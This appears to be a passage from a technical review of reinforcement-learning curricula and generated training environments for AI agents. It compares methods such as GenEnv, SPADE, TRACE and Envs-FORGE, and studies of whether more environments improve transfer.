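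The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, a teacher that maximizes regret will keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner, however rare such mazes were at first. If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has no regret on any level, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has at most ε regret on every level. Its average return on any mixture of the available levels is therefore within ε of the best possible. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

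The two theorems use the same symbol for different measures of performance. Coming within 0.01 of the best average return is much easier than coming within 0.01 of the best return on every level, so the second theorem doesn't show that regret-based training will succeed in practice. In the paper's experiments, regret-based training reduced but did not eliminate the failure, and the more advanced methods did better.

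The argument also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels where the goals conflict, and on the teacher being able to create such levels. If a verifier gave full marks for reaching the corner, the agent would learn the wrong goal more efficiently. In CoinRun, no rule for choosing levels would help if the generator could only put the coin at the right-hand end.

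## How are new environments written to fit an agent's current ability?

A developer can have a language model write new environments while the agent trains, instead of choosing among levels that a generator produces. The model receives the agent's results and writes environments that are harder, easier or different. Researchers call this *co-evolution* when the agent's failures guide the next environments and training on those environments changes the agent.

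### Why difficulty matters

GRPO needs both successes and failures to learn from a task. If the agent succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Agent's success rate | Chance of a mixed result in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% |
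| 50% | 99% |

A task that the agent solves half the time is almost always useful, but once the agent solves it 95% of the time, two-thirds of the groups of attempts are wasted.

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for REINFORCE, an older training algorithm. Under mild assumptions, the expected squared size of an update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which Rutherford and colleagues call learnability, so it is largest when the success rate is about 50%. But Guo and colleagues train their agent with GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives every group of attempts that has both successes and failures the same total squared advantage. In GRPO, a task with a 25% success rate is therefore nearly as useful as one at 50%, and it matters more to avoid success rates near 0% or 100% than to get close to 50%.

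### Aiming for a 50% success rate

GenEnv trains two 7-billion-parameter models together. One is the agent. The other, called the simulator, writes tasks, each with a goal, tool descriptions and a way to check the answer. The agent attempts a batch of variations on a task, and the simulator's reward depends on the observed success rate p̂:

reward = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

The reward is highest at a 50% success rate, and β controls how quickly it falls on either side. The system then fine-tunes the simulator on its own tasks, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. It leaves out batches with success rates below 40% or above 60%.

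The agent's success rate on the generated tasks started at 13.8% and settled at roughly 40% to 60%. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6, and its ALFWorld score from 14.2 to 54.5. The ALFWorld scores are for single steps, so they aren't comparable with the usual success rates for whole household tasks.

Success rates estimated from a few attempts are noisy. Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking two tasks in the wrong order is at most 4·exp(−2d²n/9), where n is the number of attempts at each task and d is how much further one task's success rate is from 50% than the other's. For tasks with success rates of 50% and 80%, this limit drops below 5% only after about 220 attempts at each. With eight attempts the theorem gives no guarantee, although fewer than 220 may be enough in practice.

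### Measuring the value of a hint

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both designer and agent. The designer writes an environment as a Python program, along with a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer. The agent plays the environment with and without the hint, and the difference in average return estimates regret. The agent's return with the hint shows what a better agent could achieve, which PAIRED used a second student to show. If the hint makes no difference, the agent either has mastered the environment or can't solve it even with help.

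Like other measures of regret, this one is highest for environments that the agent could solve but never does, and those give GRPO no signal. The designer's reward therefore gives regret a weight of 40% and bases the other 60% on whether the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its ordinary attempts. Even so, late in training only about a third of the environments had win rates between 20% and 80%.

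The designer also draws on a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents, which suggests a topic for each new game, and on a memory of earlier games, which supplies difficult ones to vary. The games gave the agent less help over time. The share of physics games that printed the needed formula in their opening text fell from 25% to 5%.

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on these games and tested it on eight benchmarks, where its average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 51.4 after training on a fixed set of games it had written beforehand, and 53.0 after training on RLVE, a set of 400 hand-engineered environments with adjustable difficulty. SPADE's gains averaged 13 points on the four sets of reasoning puzzles, which most resemble the training games, and 3 points on the mathematics, science and coding tests.

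All three agents trained for the same number of iterations, but this doesn't mean they used the same amount of compute. For every 64 ordinary attempts at a game, SPADE makes another 16 with the hint, and it also writes the games.

The method also worked for tool use, where the model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. Liu and colleagues did not train a tool-use agent on fixed environments for comparison. Instead, they took scores from other papers, which used different training data and sometimes different models.

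### Finding out what the agent lacks

A success rate shows that a task is hard but not why. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model compare successful and failed attempts in the environment where the agent will work. The model lists capabilities, such as finding the right customer record, and decides for each attempt whether the agent needed each capability and whether the agent used it. TRACE keeps a capability if its absence is at least 20 percentage points more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, and if it is missing from at least 10% of failures. Looking only at failures would be misleading, because an agent may skip a step just as often when it succeeds.

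Another model then writes an environment for each missing capability. Each environment keeps the original's tools and formats, but its reward depends mainly on that capability. Kang and colleagues train a separate small set of extra weights in each environment, and a learned switch chooses among these sets as the agent writes.

For the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, TRACE targeted four capabilities, including checking preconditions and reasoning about structured data. It raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 32.9% to 48.2%, while GRPO in the original environment reached 37.8% with the same training budget. On SWE-bench Verified, TRACE raised the model's score from 26.0% to 41.0%, while SWE-RL, a method designed for software tasks, reached 32.6%. The software result is the stricter test, because Kang and colleagues diagnosed and trained the agent on tasks from SWE-smith, which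 are separate from those in the benchmark.

The training loop in *Agent-World* also diagnoses failures, but across many environments. In each round, it picks five environments from each of 20 categories, writes new tasks for them and tests the agent. A language model reads the failures, identifies the weakest environments and writes guidelines for new tasks, such as tasks that practise updating records correctly. The loop then expands those environments' databases, writes the tasks and continues training.

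After two rounds, the 14-billion-parameter agent improved from 60.2% to 65.4% on τ²-bench, from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL V4, and from 29.5% to 38.1% on the database tasks in MCP-Mark. (The main text and the results table give different τ²-bench scores but the same gain.) An agent from EnvScaler also improved on all three. The second round always helped less than the first. The experiment didn't include an agent given the same amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so the gains may come partly from training for longer.

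### Harder, easier or just different

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, start with existing command-line tasks and choose how to rewrite each one. A rewrite can make the task harder, make it easier or keep its difficulty and change the content, and it can either stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones. This gives six options. The system adds an assumed change to the agent's current success rate p̂ to predict the new rate p̃, and scores each option:

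score = exp(−(p̃ − 0.5)² / (2 · 0.2²))

When a rewrite uses the same skills, the system predicts the agent's new success rate by subtracting 25 percentage points for a harder task, adding 25 for an easier one, and leaving the rate unchanged for a different one. The agent solved one log-processing task 74.7% of the time. The system made it harder, with a predicted success rate of 49.7%, by adding requirements such as handling unusual filenames. In another task, the agent had to install and monitor a live service, and it never succeeded. The system replaced the service with fixed log files, so that only the analysis remained.

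The 25-point change is a rule of thumb. Before training, the system checks that a reference solution passes the new tests, but it doesn't run the agent again to see whether the task's difficulty changed by the intended amount.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 100 rewritten tasks. Its score rose from 40.0% to 49.2% on one test from Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. The best fixed recipes, which rewrite every task in a preset way, reached 46.8% and 27.3%. All the methods used a similar number of tokens to generate tasks, though Envs-FORGE used the most.

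### Stepping stones in an open-ended game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applies the idea to Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. The agent is a neural network trained from scratch, and a separate language model writes its levels. Each level is a program that sets up the world, defines a goal and can change rules such as how much damage monsters do.

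The language model writes each new level by modifying an existing one that the agent usually solves but whose previous variations were all too hard. It uses a description of that level and the agent's success rates. One early level supplied workstations and materials so that the agent could practise making iron armour. Once the agent succeeded, the next version removed this help and expanded the goal. A fifth of the training always takes place in the ordinary game.

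The agent also earns a bonus of at least twice its recent return in the ordinary game for reaching the level's goal. Without this bonus, the agent can ignore the goal and collect easy rewards, and the language model can't distinguish a level that is too hard from one whose goal the agent ignored.

After two billion steps, the agent's average return in 1,024 new worlds was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Level replay and Sampling for Learnability did no better than ordinary training, probably because they could choose only among random map layouts. The agent made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline. It defeated gnome warriors, which appear on a deeper floor, in 15% of episodes, while the baselines never did.

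### How much does the feedback add?

Most of the headline gains are measured by comparing a trained agent with an untrained one. The table instead gives the closest comparison with training that did not adapt to the agent. The scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared between rows.

| System | What guides the new environments | What writes them | Comparison without adaptation | Scores |
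|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEnv | Success rate near 50% | A 7B model trained alongside the agent | Fixed data from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.458 vs 0.438 |
| SPADE | Value of a hint, and win rate | The agent itself | Fixed games from GPT-5.5 | 58.3 vs 53.0 |
| TRACE, one capability | Capability missing from failures | A language model | General environments from Agent World Model | 40.3 vs 38.4 |
| Envs-FORGE | Success rate on the original task | A language model | Best fixed recipe | 49.2 vs 46.8 |
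| Dreaming in Code | Success rates in the game and its levels | Qwen3-235B | Same model without the agent's results | 48.55 vs 41.12 |
| Agent-World | Diagnosis of failures | GPT-OSS-120B | None | – |

The strongest evidence that information about the agent helps comes from Dreaming in Code. Without it, the same language model wrote levels that were no more useful than the ordinary game. This version also lost the description of the earlier level, so some of the full version's advantage may come from building on that level. When the model could set goals but not change the world or its rules, the return was 42.82. Information about the agent therefore helped mainly because the model could use it to give the agent a better starting point or simpler rules.

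GenEnv's advantage over the Gemini data is small, but its agent also scored 12.3% higher than one whose simulator kept writing new tasks without learning to match their difficulty to the agent's ability. The claim that GenEnv needs 3.3 times less data is weaker, because Guo and colleagues compare the amount of Gemini data with the size of the original training set and seem to leave out the tasks that GenEnv's simulator wrote during training.

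TRACE's advantage in the table is about three of 164 test tasks. Most of its improvement came from training several capabilities and combining them, so the results are stronger evidence for the whole system than for targeting alone.

### Raising difficulty without the trained agent

In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) write harder environments without looking at the attempts of the agent they are training. They argue that an agent's failures show its weaknesses, not what makes an environment hard, and that these failures become a poor guide as the agent makes fewer mistakes.

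To define difficulty, they describe a solution as a series of scenarios σ and skills κ, where the agent applies one skill in each scenario. For a solution with L steps and a goal g,

D = Σₜ₌₁ᴸ [−log p(σₜ₋₁ | g) − log p(κₜ | σₜ₋₁, g)]

If the probabilities come from the trained model, D measures how hard the solution is for that model. Fan and colleagues replace them with how common each scenario and skill is in general. D can then grow in three ways:

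- *Scenario novelty*: a situation becomes less common, so p(σ | g) falls.
- *Skill rarity*: a situation calls for a less common skill, so p(κ | σ, g) falls.
- *Length*: the solution needs more steps, so L grows.

Suppose every scenario has a probability of 1/2 and every skill 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, each step adds 1 + 2 = 3, so a ten-step solution has a difficulty of 30. Adding a step raises it to 33, while replacing one skill with a rarer one of probability 1/16 raises it to 32.

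The formula measures how unusual one solution is, which differs from the chance of failure because a task with many possible solutions can be easy even if each one is rare. The system doesn't calculate these probabilities when it edits an environment. In practice, the formula suggests three kinds of changes that a language model can make.

### Two repair loops and a scheduler

Each new generation of an environment goes through two loops. In the planning loop, a language model lists the scenarios and skills in the current solution, changes part of the list in one of the three directions, and turns those changes into a plan. A reviewer sends the plan back for revision until it meets written criteria.

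In the environment loop, another model carries out the plan and repairs the result until the reference solution succeeds, an empty solution fails, and the environment meets general quality standards. If one direction doesn't work, the system tries another, and it stops developing that environment only when all three directions have failed.

Fan and colleagues applied this to 500 starting environments, after rejecting most of the public ones they found. They tested three strong models over 15 generations, and with the default settings, all three success rates fell to zero. For Claude Opus 5, a single change in length lowered the success rate by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 4.7 for a change in scenario and 4.0 for a change in skills.

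These environments would soon be too hard for a weaker agent, so a scheduler introduces them in order. The agent makes eight attempts at the current environment. If more than six succeed, the scheduler moves on to the next environment in that generation, or to the next generation if none remain. An agent with a 90% success rate passes this test 81% of the time, and one with a 50% success rate passes 4% of the time. In the first 50 training steps, this order produced more groups of attempts with mixed results than a random order did. The scheduler cannot return to earlier environments, so the agent can get stuck if one generation is much too hard.

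The table shows each method's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 during 200 training steps. *Ensemble* takes two or three environments that the agent failed and merges them into a harder one. *Co-evolution* writes new environments every 50 steps, based on the agent's failures.

| Model | Ensemble | Co-evolution | Environment evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.0 | 62.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 52.8 | 55.1 | 64.9 |

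Environment evolution improved the two models by 14.4 and 18.0 points. Fan and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the benchmark, which makes all of these scores somewhat optimistic. Training and testing both consisted of command-line work in Claude Code, so the result shows transfer to new tasks in a familiar domain, not to other domains.

### Does targeting failures narrow what the agent learns?

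Fan and colleagues argue that co-evolution mostly corrects wrong choices in situations the agent already reaches. This is a fair criticism of systems that only rewrite failed attempts, but Dreaming in Code can start the agent on a floor it rarely reaches by itself, and Agent-World tests the agent in 20 categories of environment to determine what to write.

SPADE provides the clearest evidence of narrowing. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents that suggest new subjects, the designer wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row, and the agent's best average fell from 58.3 to 53.5. Limiting the games to two types of skill instead of six lowered it to 53.7. But with the documents and all six skills, targeting the agent's weaknesses beat a fixed set of games written by a stronger model. An outside source of variety seems to prevent much of the narrowing while keeping the benefit of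 matching difficulty to the agent's ability.

TRACE deliberately trains only the capabilities that one kind of work requires. That suits a developer who knows where the agent will be used, but it is a poor test of whether the agent can handle unfamiliar environments.

### Was the comparison equal?

Fan and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of training environments and used Claude Opus 5 to write them. They don't report how much computing each method needed to produce them. Planning, repairing and checking up to 15 generations could take much more computing than writing a new environment from a list of weaknesses. Co-evolution also needs extra computing, because the agent has to attempt tasks before the system can write new ones. Environments written in advance can train several models.

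The co-evolution method in this comparison was the researchers' own version, and it updated its environments only every 50 steps. SPADE replaces its games every four training steps and draws on outside documents. Nobody has compared environment evolution with SPADE or GenEnv on the same model and budget.

Environment evolution also depends on the trained agent once training starts, because the scheduler uses the agent's latest eight attempts to decide when to move on. The co-evolution version does not appear to have had an equivalent. Some of the roughly nine-point lead may therefore come from matching difficulty more closely during training rather than from writing the environments without the agent.

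## Does adding more environments improve results in unseen ones?

As Cobbe and colleagues added training levels in CoinRun, agents kept getting better at new levels. But all CoinRun levels share the same rules, so practice on one helps with the others. Environments with different rules may have less in common, and each new one leaves less practice time for the others. The evidence on adding such environments is mixed. In three studies, agents improved as the number of environments grew. In a fourth, they improved and then got much worse. In a fifth, training on a filtered quarter of the environments worked better than training on all of them.

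### Where more environments helped

*Agent-World* covers the widest range of environment counts. It trained agents in 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 of its generated environments, and tested each agent on four sets of tasks: web search, tool use over several turns, database work and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments, and later additions helped less and less.

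The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average gain. Scores on the other three tests rose by about 13 points on average. The database test seems to have only 21 tasks, so its rise from 4.8% to 19.9% means about three more tasks were solved.

The starting average matches that of the untrained Qwen3-8B model, so the first step on the curve combines the effect of training at all with the effect of using ten environments. For the main agents, that training included imitating another model's attempts. The rise between 10 and 500 environments is better evidence because all of those agents were trained, but the researchers don't report whether the agents with more environments also had more tasks to practise on.

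For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hand-wrote the 400 environments that Liu and colleagues later compared with SPADE. Each is a program that generates problems, such as arrays to sort or Sudoku grids, and checks the answers. The model gives a single answer to each problem, so these environments train reasoning more than acting. The researchers set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four models on collections of up to 256 of the others. Performance on 2,500 problems from the unseen environments improved consistently as the training collection grew.

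RLVE's environments also stay useful for longer than a fixed set of problems would. Each environment starts with its easiest problems. Once the model gets at least 90% right at the hardest level so far, the system adds a harder level. It drops the easiest levels when the range becomes too wide.

Training on all 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, even with more than three times the compute. The model had already trained on the original data for over 20,000 GPU-hours and was no longer improving much, so the result shows that new environments can help a model that gains little from its old data. It doesn't show how many environments are needed.

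CUA-Gym provides the cleanest test of variety, because Wang and colleagues held the total amount of data constant. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to copy successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in imitation web applications. They then tested it on tasks from OSWorld-Verified, which mostly involve desktop programs such as spreadsheets and code editors.

| Environments | Attempts in each | Total attempts | Result |
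|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | Lowest |
| 80 | 38 | 3,000 | Modestly higher |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 | Much higher again |

Increasing the number of environments eightfold helped a little, and doubling the number of attempts helped more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more attempts can't substitute for variety, but they didn't train a model on 6,000 attempts in ten environments, so doubling the data might have helped just as much there. They also used imitation because reinforcement learning would have cost too much, so the experiment doesn't show how the number of environments affects learning by trial and error.

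### A curve that rises and then falls

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found a limit to the gains from adding environments. They assembled 200 environments in which the agent sees images, including mazes, board games, card games and visual puzzles. They kept 30 for testing and used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on increasingly large sets of the rest.

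The first runs all had the same total budget of 7,680 training samples. Performance fluctuated as the number of environments grew, and sometimes fell. This may be because a model that trains in more environments on a fixed budget gets less practice in each. With 30 environments it gets 256 samples from each, but with 170 it gets only about 45.

They therefore repeated the experiment with 256 samples per environment, regardless of the number of environments. Success in the unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the model trained on 160 had almost three times as much data. Each model was tested on 100 instances of each of the 30 test environments, so random variation in testing can't explain a drop of nearly 13 points.

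The models also got worse at environments they had trained in. On 20 environments in every training set, success peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160, even though the amount of practice in those 20 stayed the same. Something about training in the additional environments interfered with learning the original 20, which is a different problem from a failure to transfer.

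The position of the peak is less certain than its existence. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so the curve reflects only one order of adding environments. If the most disruptive environments happened to be added after the sixtieth, a different order would have moved the peak.

### What mixing costs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the images were the cause by making two versions of each of six environments. Both versions had the same rules, but one showed the state as an image and the other described it in text. For each version, they trained one model on each environment and a seventh on all six together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

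| Environment | Text, separate | Text, mixed | Images, separate | Images, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition table | 37.5 | 36.1 | 27.8 | 26.1 |
| Mini Sudoku | 82.1 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 59.1 |
| Counting rectangles | 61.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotating a matrix | 92.0 | 93.3 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Reading a matrix in a spiral | 93.7 | 94.9 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe questions | 55.8 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
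| Average | 70.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 43.2 |

Mixing lowered the average by 1.3% in text and by 10.7% with images, relative to the specialized models. Sudoku accounts for almost half of the loss with images, but results also fell in all five other environments.

These losses are relative to the specialists. The mixed model still did far better than the untrained model, which averaged 22.1% with images, about half the mixed model's score. Every run in the fixed-budget experiments used 7,680 samples, so each specialist got six times as much practice in its environment as the mixed model did. If the image versions take longer to learn, having less practice would lower the mixed model's scores more on those versions, even without interference.

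Zhu and colleagues' detailed results only weakly support their conclusion that environments with images are more prone to negative transfer. They tested each specialist in the five environments it had not trained in, giving 30 comparisons each for the image and text versions. The specialist did worse than the untrained model in nine comparisons with images and six in text, but the largest drop was 2.9 points with images and 5.5 in text. On average, training in one environment raised scores in the others by about four points in both versions. Most pairs of environments helped each other, so the pairwise results don't account for the loss from mixing.

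### When two environments pull in different directions

Gradients offer another way to look for interference. The gradient for an environment is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise its score there fastest. Let gᵢ and gⱼ be the gradients for environments i and j. If training takes a small step of size η along gᵢ, the expected score in j changes by approximately

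η · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The sign of this product depends on the angle between the two gradients, which researchers measure with the cosine:

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|)

A cosine of 1 means the gradients from the two environments point in the same direction, 0 means practice in one has no immediate effect on the other, and a negative value means practice in one makes the model worse at the other. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. A step along their sum improves the score in each environment by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the improvement if the cosine were 0.

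Zhu and colleagues estimated each environment's gradient from ten batches of ten problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The cosines between gradients were more extreme with images than with text, and several were strongly negative. Because the rules were the same in both versions, some of the conflict must come from how the model handles the images. But a gradient describes only a small step from the current weights, so two environments that conflict early in training may not conflict later.

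### Choosing 30 environments out of 200

If some environments repeat or disrupt others, a smaller set might work better. Zhu and colleagues select one by looking at what agents do in each environment:

1. They collect 40 attempts per environment, half from the model they want to train and half from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash.
2. GPT-5 divides each attempt into reusable abilities, such as identifying the target's position, and merges those that mean the same thing. Across the 200 environments, this produced 72 core abilities.
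3. Starting from an empty set, the method repeatedly adds the environment with the highest gain, until the set covers every core ability.

The gain of adding environment e to the selected set S is

gain(e | S) = new coverage − redundancy − conflict

New coverage is the total weight of the abilities that e adds, and core abilities have more weight. Redundancy is the similarity between e's abilities and those of the most similar environment in S. Conflict is the size of the most negative cosine between e's gradient and that of any environment in S, or zero if none is negative. For example, if each core ability has a weight of 1, an environment that adds two core abilities with a redundancy of 0.9 and a conflict of 0.6 gains 2 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5. An environment that adds one core ability with a redundancy of 0.2 and no conflict gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it is added first.

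The process stopped at 30 environments. The next table compares them with 30 random ones, drawn evenly from human-made categories, and with all 170 available for training. Every run used 7,680 samples. The scores are for the 30 unseen environments. Single-turn tasks need one answer, and multi-turn tasks need a series of actions.

| Training set | 4B model, single-turn | 4B model, multi-turn | 8B model, single-turn | 8B model, multi-turn |
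|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 selected, with a curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

The selected set beat the full collection throughout. The researchers had chosen it using the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts and gradients, but it also worked for the 8-billion-parameter model and for InternVL3-8B, a model from another family. For the two Qwen models, training in 30 random environments made multi-turn performance worse than before training.

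Part of the advantage came from the extra practice in each environment. When the 4-billion-parameter model had 256 samples from each of the 170 environments, it scored 20.5 on single-turn tasks, close to the 21.0 it scored with the selected set. On multi-turn tasks it scored 9.8, compared with 12.2 with the selected set, so selection still helped there, even with less than a fifth of the data.

The selection also used some information about the tests. The researchers profiled all 200 environments, including the 30 they kept for testing, so the list of abilities to cover included those that the test environments need. A developer who doesn't know which environments an agent will work in can't profile them.

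The curriculum in the last row starts with text hints, such as a description of the image or an explanation of the rules, and removes them in stages. Within each stage, the problems get larger. The curriculum helped most on multi-turn tasks, probably because a model that can't read the image at first has few successes to learn from.

### Is it variety or the absence of conflict?

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and also tried two simpler ways of measuring diversity. Both turn each environment's description or code into a list of numbers, then choose environments whose numbers are as far apart as possible. All scores are for the 4-billion-parameter model in unseen environments, without the curriculum.

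| How the environments were chosen | Number | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Without the conflict penalty | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Different code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Different descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Random | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |

Without the conflict penalty, the method did about as well as random choice. This is the strongest evidence that conflict between environments matters, because that version still covered every ability and avoided repetition.

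It also weakens the paper's conclusion that abilities measure diversity better than code or descriptions do. Neither of the simpler methods had a conflict penalty. Without that penalty, choosing by abilities scored 18.5 and 6.8, while choosing by code scored 18.6 and 9.9. Most of the full method's lead may come from avoiding conflict, and the code-based method might work just as well with the same penalty.

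### Fewer, better-filtered tasks at the command line

The fifth study is about agents that fix bugs or configure systems at the command line. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) started with TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic environments. A language model checked each one for eight kinds of fault, such as a weak verifier or a task description that didn't match the scoring, and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them. The researchers removed these environments, then any others that GPT-5.4 failed twice. They call the remaining 3,500 or so the River set.

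They trained four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered set, using the same starting models and learning algorithm as TMax. On average, the gain from reinforcement learning was 106% larger with the filtered set than with the full collection on the Terminal-Bench-Lite benchmark, and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For example, if the full collection had raised a score by five points, a 106% larger gain would be about ten points.

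The scores for the full collection come from the TMax developers' own report, and Yao and colleagues ran their training on somewhat different infrastructure. The comparison also lacks a group trained on 3,500 unfiltered environments, and the filter changed the number of environments, the reliability of their scoring and their difficulty together. The result shows that 3,500 good environments can produce better results than 15,000 of mixed quality, but it doesn't show that adding more good ones wouldn't help.

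In another experiment, Yao and colleagues reduced the variety of the training tasks. They sorted the filtered environments into eight domains, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only some of those domains, and tested it on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight.

| Training domains | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 32.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% |
| 4 | 53.6% |
| 6 | 55.2% |
| 8 | 53.9% |

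An agent trained only on debugging and systems tasks, in about 800 environments, achieved more than three-quarters of the gain from training on all eight domains. Its success rate on data tasks, which it never practised, rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. With 300 test tasks, each score has a margin of error of almost six points, so the differences among four, six and eight domains are too small to be meaningful. The lower score with two domains could also be due to having fewer environments.

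Yao and colleagues explain this by separating skills from behaviours. Skills, such as writing a correct search command, come mostly from earlier training. Reinforcement learning mainly changes behaviours, such as checking results or abandoning an approach that keeps failing, and these are useful in any domain. To test this, they tried to predict from an attempt's record whether it had succeeded. Given one successful and one failed attempt, a predictor that used 12 features of the agent's behaviour ranked them correctly 74% of the time. One that used the skills in the record was right about 55% of the time, close to chance.

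A behaviour that predicts success doesn't necessarily cause it. Rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing made them check more often but didn't help them solve more tasks. Penalizing repeated commands did improve performance.

Variety still mattered in the data used before reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned one model on 13,600 recorded attempts from a few sources and another on the same number from many sources. The two scored about the same at first, but after identical reinforcement learning the second scored much higher. This fits the explanation, since an agent can't combine skills it never learned. It also suggests that developers may gain more from varying the recordings an agent imitates than from varying its later practice.

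### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things when they added environments.

| Study | Environments compared | What stayed the same | Unseen tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World* | 0 to 1,978 | Not reported | Benchmarks of tool use | Rises, more slowly after 500 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Up to 256 | Total computing | 50 reasoning environments | Rises |
| Wang and colleagues (CUA-Gym) | 10 and 80 | Total attempts | Desktop tasks | Rises modestly |
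| Zhu and colleagues | Up to 160 | Samples per environment | 30 visual environments | Peaks at 60, then falls |
| Yao and colleagues | About 15,000 and 3,500 | Starting models and algorithm | Command-line benchmarks | Better with the filtered set |

The word "environment" also means different things in these studies. In RLVE it is a generator with its own rules and an endless supply of problems. In Agent-World it is a database with a set of tools. In TMax it is usually a single task, and all the tasks use the same command line. Under the definition that Zhang, Kong and colleagues propose, Yao and colleagues mostly removed tasks rather than environments. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the curves in Agent-World and RLVE, which come from adding new tools or new kinds of problem.

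The sharpest disagreement is between RLVE and Zhu and colleagues. Both trained on collections of puzzles and tested on unseen puzzles, so the distance between training and testing doesn't explain the disagreement. The training budget doesn't explain it either, because Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall as they added environments, whether they fixed the total budget or the budget per environment.

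Images are the most likely cause. A model that misreads the picture fails whether or not it understands the puzzle. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, describing the image in text more than doubled the untrained model's single-turn success, from 13.5% to 29.4%. Adding environments where the model rarely succeeds may provide little useful training signal. The six-environment experiment also suggests that images are the cause, although it covers far fewer environments than the curve.

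RLVE's adjustable difficulty could be another reason. Zhu and colleagues tried the same kind of adjustment on their 30 selected environments, but it raised scores in unseen environments only slightly, from 21.0 to 21.2 on single-turn tasks and from 12.2 to 13.7 on multi-turn tasks. They didn't try it on the full collection, where it might have made more difference.

The number of environments hardly mattered on tests that were less like the training. Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on three general benchmarks of reasoning about images, with questions from subjects such as mathematics. Scores changed by less than two points whether the model had trained on 30 random environments, 30 selected ones or all 170. Agent-World's agents improved on benchmarks they had not trained for, but those benchmarks, like the training, involve calling tools and keeping track of records.

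A developer deciding whether to add environments can check for the interference that Zhu and colleagues found without knowing where the agent will be used. If scores fall in the environments already in training while the amount of practice in each stays the same, the new ones are interfering. Counting environments or sorting them by subject won't reveal this, since the random sets in that study were already balanced across human-made categories.

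## Do generated environments transfer better than hand-built ones?

Training in generated environments often improves an agent's results elsewhere, but so does training in hand-built ones. Comparing the two requires training separate groups of agents in each kind and testing them all on the same unfamiliar tasks. Few experiments have done this, and their results are mixed.

### What hand-built suites achieve

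Xi and colleagues provide the most systematic baseline. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model in WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft). Training in one environment raised the score there by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other four environments, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

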